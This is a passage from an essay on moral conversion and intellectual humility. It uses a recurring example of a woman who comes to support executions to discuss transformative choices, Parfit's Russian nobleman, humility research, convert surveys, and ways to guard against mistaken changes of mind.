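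Her argument explains why both refusals are understandable. But it gives neither side a reason to think its present way of judging is the better one, and someone who grew up in a racist movement could refuse to meet his neighbours on the same grounds. The danger is also smaller than the story suggests, because most ordinary exposure changes people little. Even the Unification Church's overnight workshops failed to win over most guests. Fear of being changed is more reasonable when someone is about to give up her old friends and live entirely among people who share one outlook.

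### Choosing to become someone else

Taking a job in a new city can be a decision of that sort, and it may turn out to be a transformative experience in Paul's sense. People usually choose between two futures by imagining each and seeing which they prefer. Ruth could not have done this at thirty, because she could not imagine what it would be like to believe that executions are just.

She could have asked people who had already changed their minds in the same way. But if they had told her they were glad to have changed, they would have been judging by their new values. Both supporters and opponents of executions are usually glad to hold the views they do. Reports of satisfaction might help someone choosing a career or deciding whether to have a child, because her own later satisfaction is a large part of what she wants to know. They are much less help to someone who wants to know which moral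 view is correct.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had described the difficulty in a 2006 essay on big decisions, which she discussed under the headings of opting, converting and drifting. A person opts when she knowingly makes an irreversible choice that will transform her. The difficulty is that she may rank the outcomes differently before and after the choice, so there may be no single set of preferences by which to call it rational. Converting makes this problem acute because someone who sets out to convert is choosing the new values directly, rather than acquiring them as a side effect, as an emigrant might.

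People drift when they take one small step after another and never face the larger decision. They may agree to each step even if they would have refused the whole change. Ruth seems to have drifted in this way. She decided to accept a job, go to dinner with some prosecutors and borrow a book, but she never decided whether to become a supporter of executions.

### The Russian's promise

Some people foresee a change of mind and try to guard against it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that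 his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he is gone and that the man who has replaced him is a corrupted later self.

In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document. Normally the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. But Parfit suggests that the wife may feel she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from it.

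The original Ulysses is an easier case, because he recovers once the ship has passed the island and is glad that his crew ignored him. The Russian may never be glad to have been overruled. His wife has to decide whether his earlier or his later wishes count, and there are reasons for either choice.

When the young man inherits, he will have a great deal of money to lose by keeping his ideals. That gives him a reason to distrust his later judgement, whether or not socialism is right. Suppose he thinks that if his ideals fade, there is an 80 per cent chance that greed will be the cause and a 20 per cent chance that he will have learned something. If they do fade, the document would then be four times as likely to prevent a mistake as to prevent a correction. He should sign it unless giving the land away wrongly would be more than four times as bad as keeping it wrongly. The older man may also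 have forgotten why he was a socialist. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even if their later evidence no longer does.

The older man can reply that he has lived longer, managed an estate and held both views, while the young man had held only one. He may have seen land reforms fail and peasants sell their plots to moneylenders. He also has to live with the result. If people can always bind their older selves, they will be stuck with what they believed at twenty-five, including their mistakes.

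Readers tend to side with the young Russian, but this may be because they like his ideals. Another young nobleman might believe that peasants are fit only to serve and sign a document forbidding any future sale of land to them. By fifty, he has come to know the peasants and is ashamed of the document. Hardly anyone would want his wife to keep her promise to uphold it. If a self had authority simply because it came first or last, the wives would have to treat both men the same way, either refusing both or helping both.

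So neither man seems to have authority just because of when he lives. This fits Hedden's general view in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, when we ask whether someone is rational, the relation between their earlier and later selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. On that view, the Russian at twenty-five should treat the Russian at fifty as he would any other adviser, and ask how well informed and trustworthy he is likely to be. The older man should ask the same about the younger.

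The promise and the gift of land also raise moral questions, some of which don't depend on which self judges better. If the peasants have a right to the land, the wife should refuse to revoke the document whatever either self wants. If she is unsure, she can consider how her husband changed. She may remember more accurately than he does whether his doubts about socialism began when he saw a reform fail or when his father died and left him the estate.

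## Does intellectual humility help, and what can a person do?

Intellectually humble people seem to judge arguments somewhat better than others do, but nobody has shown that humility keeps people from converting to mistaken views. A convert can also take precautions, such as writing down what she believes and putting off irreversible decisions. The evidence for these precautions is mostly indirect, because researchers have tested them on single opinions or not at all.

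### Asking people how humble they are

Psychologists usually measure intellectual humility, the recognition that one's knowledge and reasoning have limits, by asking people about themselves. Mark Leary and his colleagues published a six-item scale in 2017, on which people rate how well statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" describe them. Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse had published a longer scale the year before. It has 22 items in four groups:

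- Independence of intellect and ego. People score low if they feel attacked when someone disagrees with ideas that are important to them.
- Openness to revising one's viewpoint. People score high if they say new information could change their important beliefs.
- Respect for others' viewpoints. People score high if they can respect someone who disagrees with them in important ways.
- Lack of intellectual overconfidence. People score low if they think their ideas are usually better than other people's.

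Two very different people can get the same total on a scale like this. One might respect everybody but never change his mind, while the other might change his mind readily but despise people who don't.

The more obvious difficulty is that people have to rate their own humility. Dogmatic people who believe they are open-minded will rate themselves highly, and humble people who notice their lapses may rate themselves lower. The correlations between people's self-ratings and their acquaintances' ratings of them are positive but only small to moderate. Even a correlation of .3 would leave 91 per cent of the variation in one set of ratings unexplained by the other. People who like to present themselves well also tend to score higher.

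Researchers get more trustworthy answers when they ask about a particular event, such as whether, during a recent quarrel, someone looked for reasons she might be wrong. These answers vary a good deal between situations, so a person who is humble about her cooking may not be humble about the death penalty.

Some researchers watch what people do instead. In one test for children, the humble choice is to pass a question to a friend who knows more. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand (2025) offers a behavioural measure of open-mindedness in which people try to argue for a view they reject so convincingly that its supporters think they share it. Ruth could try this with Daniel as the judge. She ought to do well because she used to agree with him, and if she fails, she has probably forgotten her old view. But passing would show only that she understands Daniel's view, and a skilled propagandist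 might pass too.

### What humble people do better

People who score high on intellectual humility tend to show less myside bias and to read more from the other side. They are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, including arguments against their own beliefs. They know more general facts, and they are less likely to claim they have seen a statement before when they haven't. These results are more encouraging than those on reasoning ability, where skilled reasoners favored their own side about as much as everyone else did.

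Some of these connections are not very surprising, though. People who say on a questionnaire that they welcome opposing views will probably read more of them. Most of the research also measured humility and its supposed benefits at the same time, so it cannot establish whether one causes the other. Intelligent or agreeable people might score well on both. These studies were also done mainly in rich Western countries.

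A better test is to make people humbler and see what happens. In one randomised trial, people kept a diary about important issues for a month, some writing as if they were watching themselves from a distance and others from their own point of view. The first group's writing became humbler relative to the second group's. But someone can learn to write more humbly without judging any better.

Another method is to ask people to explain, step by step, how a policy they support would work. Philip Fernbach and his colleagues reported in 2013 that this made people's political views less extreme. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes attempts to repeat the work with 1,054 people in total. The participants realised that they understood the policies less well than they had thought, but their views stayed as extreme as before.

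### Are humble people easier to convert?

Someone who readily admits she could be wrong may be harder for a recruiter to persuade. In *Intellectual humility: from views of knowledge to views of people*, Krumrei-Mancuso (2019) describes giving American adults an anonymous person's argument on a political topic and finding that the less humble participants were more likely to change their views. She suggests that humble people who hear one side of a question remember that there is another side they have not heard.

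This result is weaker than it looks. After reading the argument, people who had agreed with the position agreed less, and people who had disagreed agreed more. An argument that persuaded people should have moved both groups the same way. Both groups would also have moved towards the middle if some people had answered carelessly the first time. The experiment may therefore show only that humble people give steadier answers.

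Humility could make people better at judging dubious movements but also bring them into contact with more of them. Humble people are more willing to befriend political opponents, and friendship is one of the main routes to conversion. Suppose a humble person gets to know three dubious movements in her life and has a 1 per cent chance of joining each, while a less humble person gets to know one and has a 2 per cent chance of joining it. Her overall risk is about 3 per cent and his is 2 per cent, even though she is the better judge of each movement. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured people's humility and then followed them long enough to see who converted to what.

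What a person is humble about probably matters too. Lester, the linguist who joined Miss Lee's group, admitted that he had not reconciled its doctrine with his intellect. His humility led him to distrust his own doubts, when he might have done better to question his new friends' answers.

### Are converts humbler than other people?

DiPaolo thinks that having been wrong about something important can make a person less careful, even though it ought to make them more careful. In *I'm, like, a very smart person* (2021), he explains how with the example of Donna, who gave to charity last month and would like to spend this month's money on herself. She might think her gift has earned her a little selfishness. Or she might think her gift proves she is generous, so spending the money on herself isn't selfish. Psychologists call the first kind of reasoning moral credits and the second moral credentials.

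A convert can treat her change of mind as evidence that she is open-minded. Ruth might tell herself that, since she once gave up the moral view she was surest of, declining to hear Daniel out is just a sensible use of her time. This is worse than knowingly indulging herself, because she sees nothing to correct. The mistake is also easy to make, because a convert who has shown that she does not just believe what her parents taught her may not notice that people are now accusing her of something else.

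Citing one's credentials is sometimes reasonable. DiPaolo points out that a child's parent may do some things that a stranger may not. Ruth's conversion is some evidence that she was open to argument in her early thirties, but poor evidence that she still is at forty. How good it was even then depends on what she sacrificed by changing her mind. *On the Value of Changing Your Mind* asks why people praise thinkers such as the philosopher Hilary Putnam for changing their minds, when everyone ought to follow the evidence anyway, and concentrates on changes that involve great sacrifice. A change of mind is better evidence of openness when it loses someone friends than when her friends applaud it, and Ruth lost some friends and gained others.

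DiPaolo concludes that higher-order evidence of one's own intellectual virtues, even when true, can make a person complacent, and that a complacent person will brush aside evidence of her faults. He compares such evidence to a drug that works only after the symptoms have gone. Telling Ruth that she scored in the top tenth on a humility scale might therefore harm her.

DiPaolo does not claim to have shown that intellectual self-licensing happens often. Some psychologists consider moral licensing a reliable finding, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to rely heavily on recent psychological results that may not replicate. He thinks intellectual self-licensing probably does occur, and he sets out the conditions under which it would be a mistake.

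Surveys of religious converts provide a rough check. Pew Research Center's *The “Zeal of the Convert”* (2009) compared Americans who had changed religion, or had joined one after growing up without any, with those who still belonged to the religion of their childhood:

| | Converts | Lifelong members |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | 69% | 62% |
| Certain that God exists | 82% | 77% |
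| Share their views on God at least weekly | 29% | 20% |
| Say theirs is the one true faith | 27% | 22% |

The last row comes closest to measuring closed-mindedness, and the gap is only five points. Just over a quarter of converts said that theirs was the one true faith. Among Mormons, lifelong members were more likely than converts to say so.

Beider (2021), in *The Zeal of the Convert Revisited*, found in a later survey, from 2014, that converts within the main American traditions tended to be less committed than lifelong members. The exceptions were converts who had grown up in strict denominations. Beider thinks converts keep some of the religious habits they grew up with and combine them with new ones. If so, a zealous convert may have been zealous already. Arthur Koestler, for example, was an ardent Zionist before he was an ardent communist.

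A more recent comparison, Pew Research Center's *Vance is among 1.5% of Americans who have converted to Catholicism* (2026), found that 38 per cent of converts attend Mass every week, compared with 28 per cent of people raised as Catholics. The two groups do not differ significantly in how often they pray or go to confession. Nearly half of the converts said their main reason for joining was a Catholic spouse or a wish to marry in the church, so many may not have changed their outlook much.

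All these surveys count only the converts who stayed. They miss people who joined a church, lost interest and left, while lifelong members who lose interest often still identify with their church. This probably makes converts look keener than they are on average. None of the surveys measured humility. Researchers would have to test people before and after conversion, as the Dutch survey did for personality, to find out whether it makes them humbler. For now there is no good evidence that it does, and little evidence that it makes them fanatical.

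### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair does not help them much. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a more specific instruction. In one experiment, students with firm views on capital punishment read about research on whether it deters murder. People usually find more faults in research that contradicts their views. The researchers told some students to be as objective as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction reduced the bias more, and it also worked better in an experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

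The instruction probably helps because it tells people what to do. A biased reader told to be fair will agree, since he believes he already is. But later tests of techniques for reducing bias have had inconsistent results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Coming up with arguments for the other side generally makes people more open to it. *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* reports three preregistered experiments with 2,734 people, in which this worked less well when participants tried to think like someone who held that view. They seem to have produced arguments that appealed to that person's values rather than their own. Ruth should therefore look for the objections to executions that trouble her most, rather than what she thinks a soft-hearted defence lawyer would say.

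She can also use the method on her friends' arguments. When a prosecutor tells her about a murderer who killed again after his release, she can ask how she would have judged an equally moving story about an innocent man on death row.

The method is risky because arguments that people think up themselves tend to persuade them more, and for longer, than arguments they hear from others. If Miss Lee had asked a hesitant recruit to spend an evening defending her doctrine, he might well have talked himself into it. So it is safest to argue against whichever view one's company favours.

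### Keeping a record

People who change their minds often misremember what they used to think. The students who discussed busing and those who read about spanking could have looked up their old views if they had kept copies of their completed questionnaires. Keeping such a record takes very little effort and plainly solves the memory problem, though nobody seems to have tested whether it leads to better moral judgements.

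The record needs to contain reasons as well as verdicts. At thirty, Ruth could have written that she was 90 per cent sure the state may never kill a prisoner, that her main reason was the prisoner's helplessness, and that she would reconsider if someone showed her a case in which helplessness did not matter. Five years later, she could have looked for an argument that answered that reason. If she found one, she would have a better defence of her conversion than a story about squeamishness. If nobody had answered it and she had simply stopped thinking about it, she would have learned something about how she changed.

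She should also write down what she thinks of the people on the other side, because if she later joins them, she will find it hard to believe that they once struck her as callous. She should keep the record herself, because in the choice-blindness experiments people trusted a false record of their own answers and sometimes shifted their views towards it.

A person cannot learn from a record which of her views was right. The record may even make her stubborn if she treats it as a commitment to her earlier view. It is most useful as evidence of why she held a view, like an actuary's notes on the reasons for a premium.

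### Asking people outside the group

Few of the converts Lofland and Stark studied had close ties to outsiders who objected. This is weak evidence that outsiders protect people from conversion, because people who keep their outside friends may have already been less interested in the group. But an outsider can mention objections that nobody inside will raise. There is also some evidence that people whose friends all share their ideology become more resistant to changing it.

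How much Ruth learns from an outsider depends on whom she asks. Her old friends want her back, so they are not neutral. If they all talk to one another, their five opinions may be worth little more than one. She would learn more from three other people: Daniel, who went the opposite way; someone who used to support executions for the same reasons as her new friends and stopped; and someone who knows her well and has no strong view about punishment. The third person can't tell her what murderers deserve, but may have noticed when she started to change and whom she was seeing at the time.

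A convert should talk to her friends before she has made up her mind. Once she has announced her new view, she will be defending it, and they will be deciding whether to stay friends with her.

### Waiting

In Eileen Barker's study, most people who joined the Unification Church soon left it. Anyone who gives up a marriage or a house in the first month of such a commitment is therefore doing so for something that will probably not last.

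Waiting can also do harm, but often much less than acting too soon. Suppose a convert wants to give an inheritance of $100,000 to her new cause, and a year's delay would reduce the good it does by 5 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that she will discover within the year that the cause is a bad one, giving now loses $10,000 on average, while waiting loses the equivalent of about $4,500. If the chance is only 1 per cent, she should give the money now.

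The delay must give her a chance to learn something. A year spent entirely among believers will probably make her more confident, whether or not they are right. In the Swedish experiments with false answers, many people had drifted back towards their original opinions after a week, but they had spent that week living their ordinary lives.

Some decisions cannot wait. If a man becomes convinced that slavery is wrong on the night a fugitive knocks at his door, he has to decide at once whether to let her in, and sending her away is as irreversible as letting her in.

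### Arguments one cannot refute

Most people ignore clever arguments for outrageous conclusions. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this habit in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), an essay he first published in 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theory that Venus had once been a comet, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but whose theories contradicted his and one another's. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

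The reasoning behind this is sound. If false arguments on some subject convince a person as often as true ones do, his being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true. Even if he is a fairly good judge, convinced by 80 per cent of true arguments and 40 per cent of false ones, a convincing argument for a claim he thought 5 per cent likely should raise his confidence only to about 10 per cent.

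Alexander uses the same idea to explain why so many violent Islamists are engineers. He suggests that clever engineers have seldom lost an argument badly, so they have never learned to distrust arguments. When someone gives them a persuasive case for terrorism, they accept the conclusion. A less confident person would dismiss it on the grounds that you can prove anything with arguments. This guess is ingenious, but it fits the evidence less well than Gambetta and Hertog's explanation. If it were right, we would expect to find clever people of every kind among jihadists, but few are humanities students.

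One of Alexander's readers, a law student, gave a better example. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people it considered unfit. Educated people generally found the scientific and legal arguments for such laws very convincing. Eight of the nine judges agreed, including some of the most admired in the court's history. Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons, and perhaps he had none that he could have defended against his colleagues.

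But few experts on moral questions are as reliable as the archaeology professors are on ancient history. Someone in 1750 who distrusted his own judgement about slavery would have found that most respectable authorities favoured it. Alexander also goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right. By his own reasoning, a convincing argument is worthless only to someone who cannot tell good arguments from bad at all. Refusing to act on the argument is usually enough, and one can still give it some weight.

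### The abolitionist and the fanatic

Benjamin Franklin at first resisted the case against slavery and later accepted it. If he had made it a rule never to act on an argument for a strange conclusion, he would have gone on resisting. The same rule would have kept a young engineer from joining a terrorist group. Alexander thinks people without such a rule are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

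A person might reasonably act on a fairly good argument when doing so means giving something up herself, but require overwhelming proof when it means hurting somebody else. This rule could stop the engineer without stopping Franklin. How convincing the argument feels can't distinguish the two cases, since both men may have felt the same. Slaveholders who accepted the case against slavery had to stop doing something to other people and give up what they gained from it, while a man who accepts the case for terrorism has to start doing something terrible to people who have not agreed to it.

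John Brown, the American abolitionist, sheltered fugitive slaves, and in 1856 he led a party that dragged five pro-slavery settlers from their homes in Kansas and killed them. He was right about slavery both times, but under this rule he needed much stronger grounds for the killings than for the shelter.

A second difference is that Franklin could check some of what he had heard. Defenders of slavery said that black people lacked the capacity to learn, and he could test this by visiting a school. The engineer's recruiter may also make checkable claims about what the enemy has done or what the scriptures say, but he is likely to discourage the engineer from asking anyone outside the group.

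Asking the people who will bear the consequences also helps. Slaves ran away when they could, and their owners should have taken this as evidence that slavery was wrong. The passengers on a train would not consent to die for the engineer's cause. This check fails when those affected cannot speak, as with animals. It also fails when they are the ones doing wrong, since a slaveholder would have objected to losing his slaves.

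None of these checks is perfect. Refusing to act can hurt people, as when a parent who rejects medicine on principle has a sick child. People who habitually dismiss arguments also treat carrying on as before as the safe choice, but continuing slavery was not safe for the slaves. The checks are still better than a blanket refusal to act on arguments, because they put most of the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the harm.

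They give Ruth an uncomfortable reason to hold off campaigning for executions, even if she thinks it somewhat more likely than not that murderers deserve them. Daniel's view requires no such caution. An execution is irreversible, and the prisoner has not agreed to it. Ruth can reply that sparing a murderer wrongs his victims, and if she is right, refusing to execute him is not harmless. But a court that wrongly spares a prisoner can still keep him locked up, while it can do nothing for one it wrongly executes.

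### Can a humble person have convictions?

Most philosophers and psychologists who write about humility say it is compatible with strong commitment, in reply to the worry that a person who keeps doubting herself might never act. Hannon and Kidd (2024), in *Is Intellectual Humility Compatible with Political Conviction?*, call compatibility the standard view. Michael Lynch, for instance, says that humility is not opposed to conviction, and Duncan Pritchard thinks a humble person may keep her view when she has good reason to trust her judgement.

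Hannon and Kidd agree that someone can have both, but doubt that the two go together as easily as this suggests. Humble people seek out opponents, and the political scientist Diana Mutz found that people who mix with opponents become more tolerant but take less part in politics. She thinks they take less part mostly for social reasons, however. People with friends on both sides keep quiet to avoid quarrels, and their beliefs may not have changed.

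Humble people also tend to empathise with their opponents. The philosopher Olivia Bailey argues that it is hard to keep seeing a situation from another person's point of view without coming to think their response is partly right. Hannon and Kidd answer that one can understand why a man is furious with a colleague and still think he should not be. That is surely possible, but Ruth's history suggests it is not easy, since she came to understand the prosecutors and eventually agreed with them.

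Hannon and Kidd's most serious worry is that humble people will judge their own evidence accurately and find that it does not support much confidence. Most political questions are very complicated. People's opinions also come in packages. An American's view on abortion is a good guide to his views on climate change, gun control and the minimum wage, though these questions have little to do with one another. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues that people should be suspicious of holding a whole package. If a person had an even chance of being right about each of eight unrelated questions, the chance of being right about all eight would be one in 256. The questions may be less separate than Joshi supposes, since a single value such as liberty could settle several of them. Still, if Ruth has also taken up the prosecutors' opinions on drugs, immigration and taxes since she met them, she probably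 did not reason her way to each one.

The psychological evidence is mixed. Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann found that humbler people held political views as strong as other people's. Other researchers have found that people who are humble about politics are less certain and less committed. Both findings could be true if they concern different kinds of humility, since someone may be humble in general but quite sure about abortion.

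Much of the conflict between humility and conviction disappears if conviction means willingness to act rather than certainty. A doctor who is 80 per cent sure of a diagnosis can treat the patient wholeheartedly and still order another test. Humility does rule out refusing the test. But it does not require people to be equally hesitant about everything, since their grounds for thinking slavery wrong are far better than their grounds for preferring a particular tax policy.

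Hannon and Kidd also describe political quietism, in which people respond to complexity by standing back. They find versions of it in conservatives such as Edmund Burke and Michael Oakeshott. A quietist declines causes she has no time to study properly, stays out of debates she has not prepared for, and remembers how quickly her knowledge goes out of date. She isn't apathetic, and if more people followed her example, fewer would embarrass themselves. But a quietist in Virginia in 1800 would have left the question of slavery to people who had studied it, and many of those people owned slaves.

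Ruth can stand back from one question without giving up on the rest. She cares about the families of murder victims, and she could spend her evenings helping them through trials or raising money for their children. That would be worth doing whether she or Daniel is right about executions.
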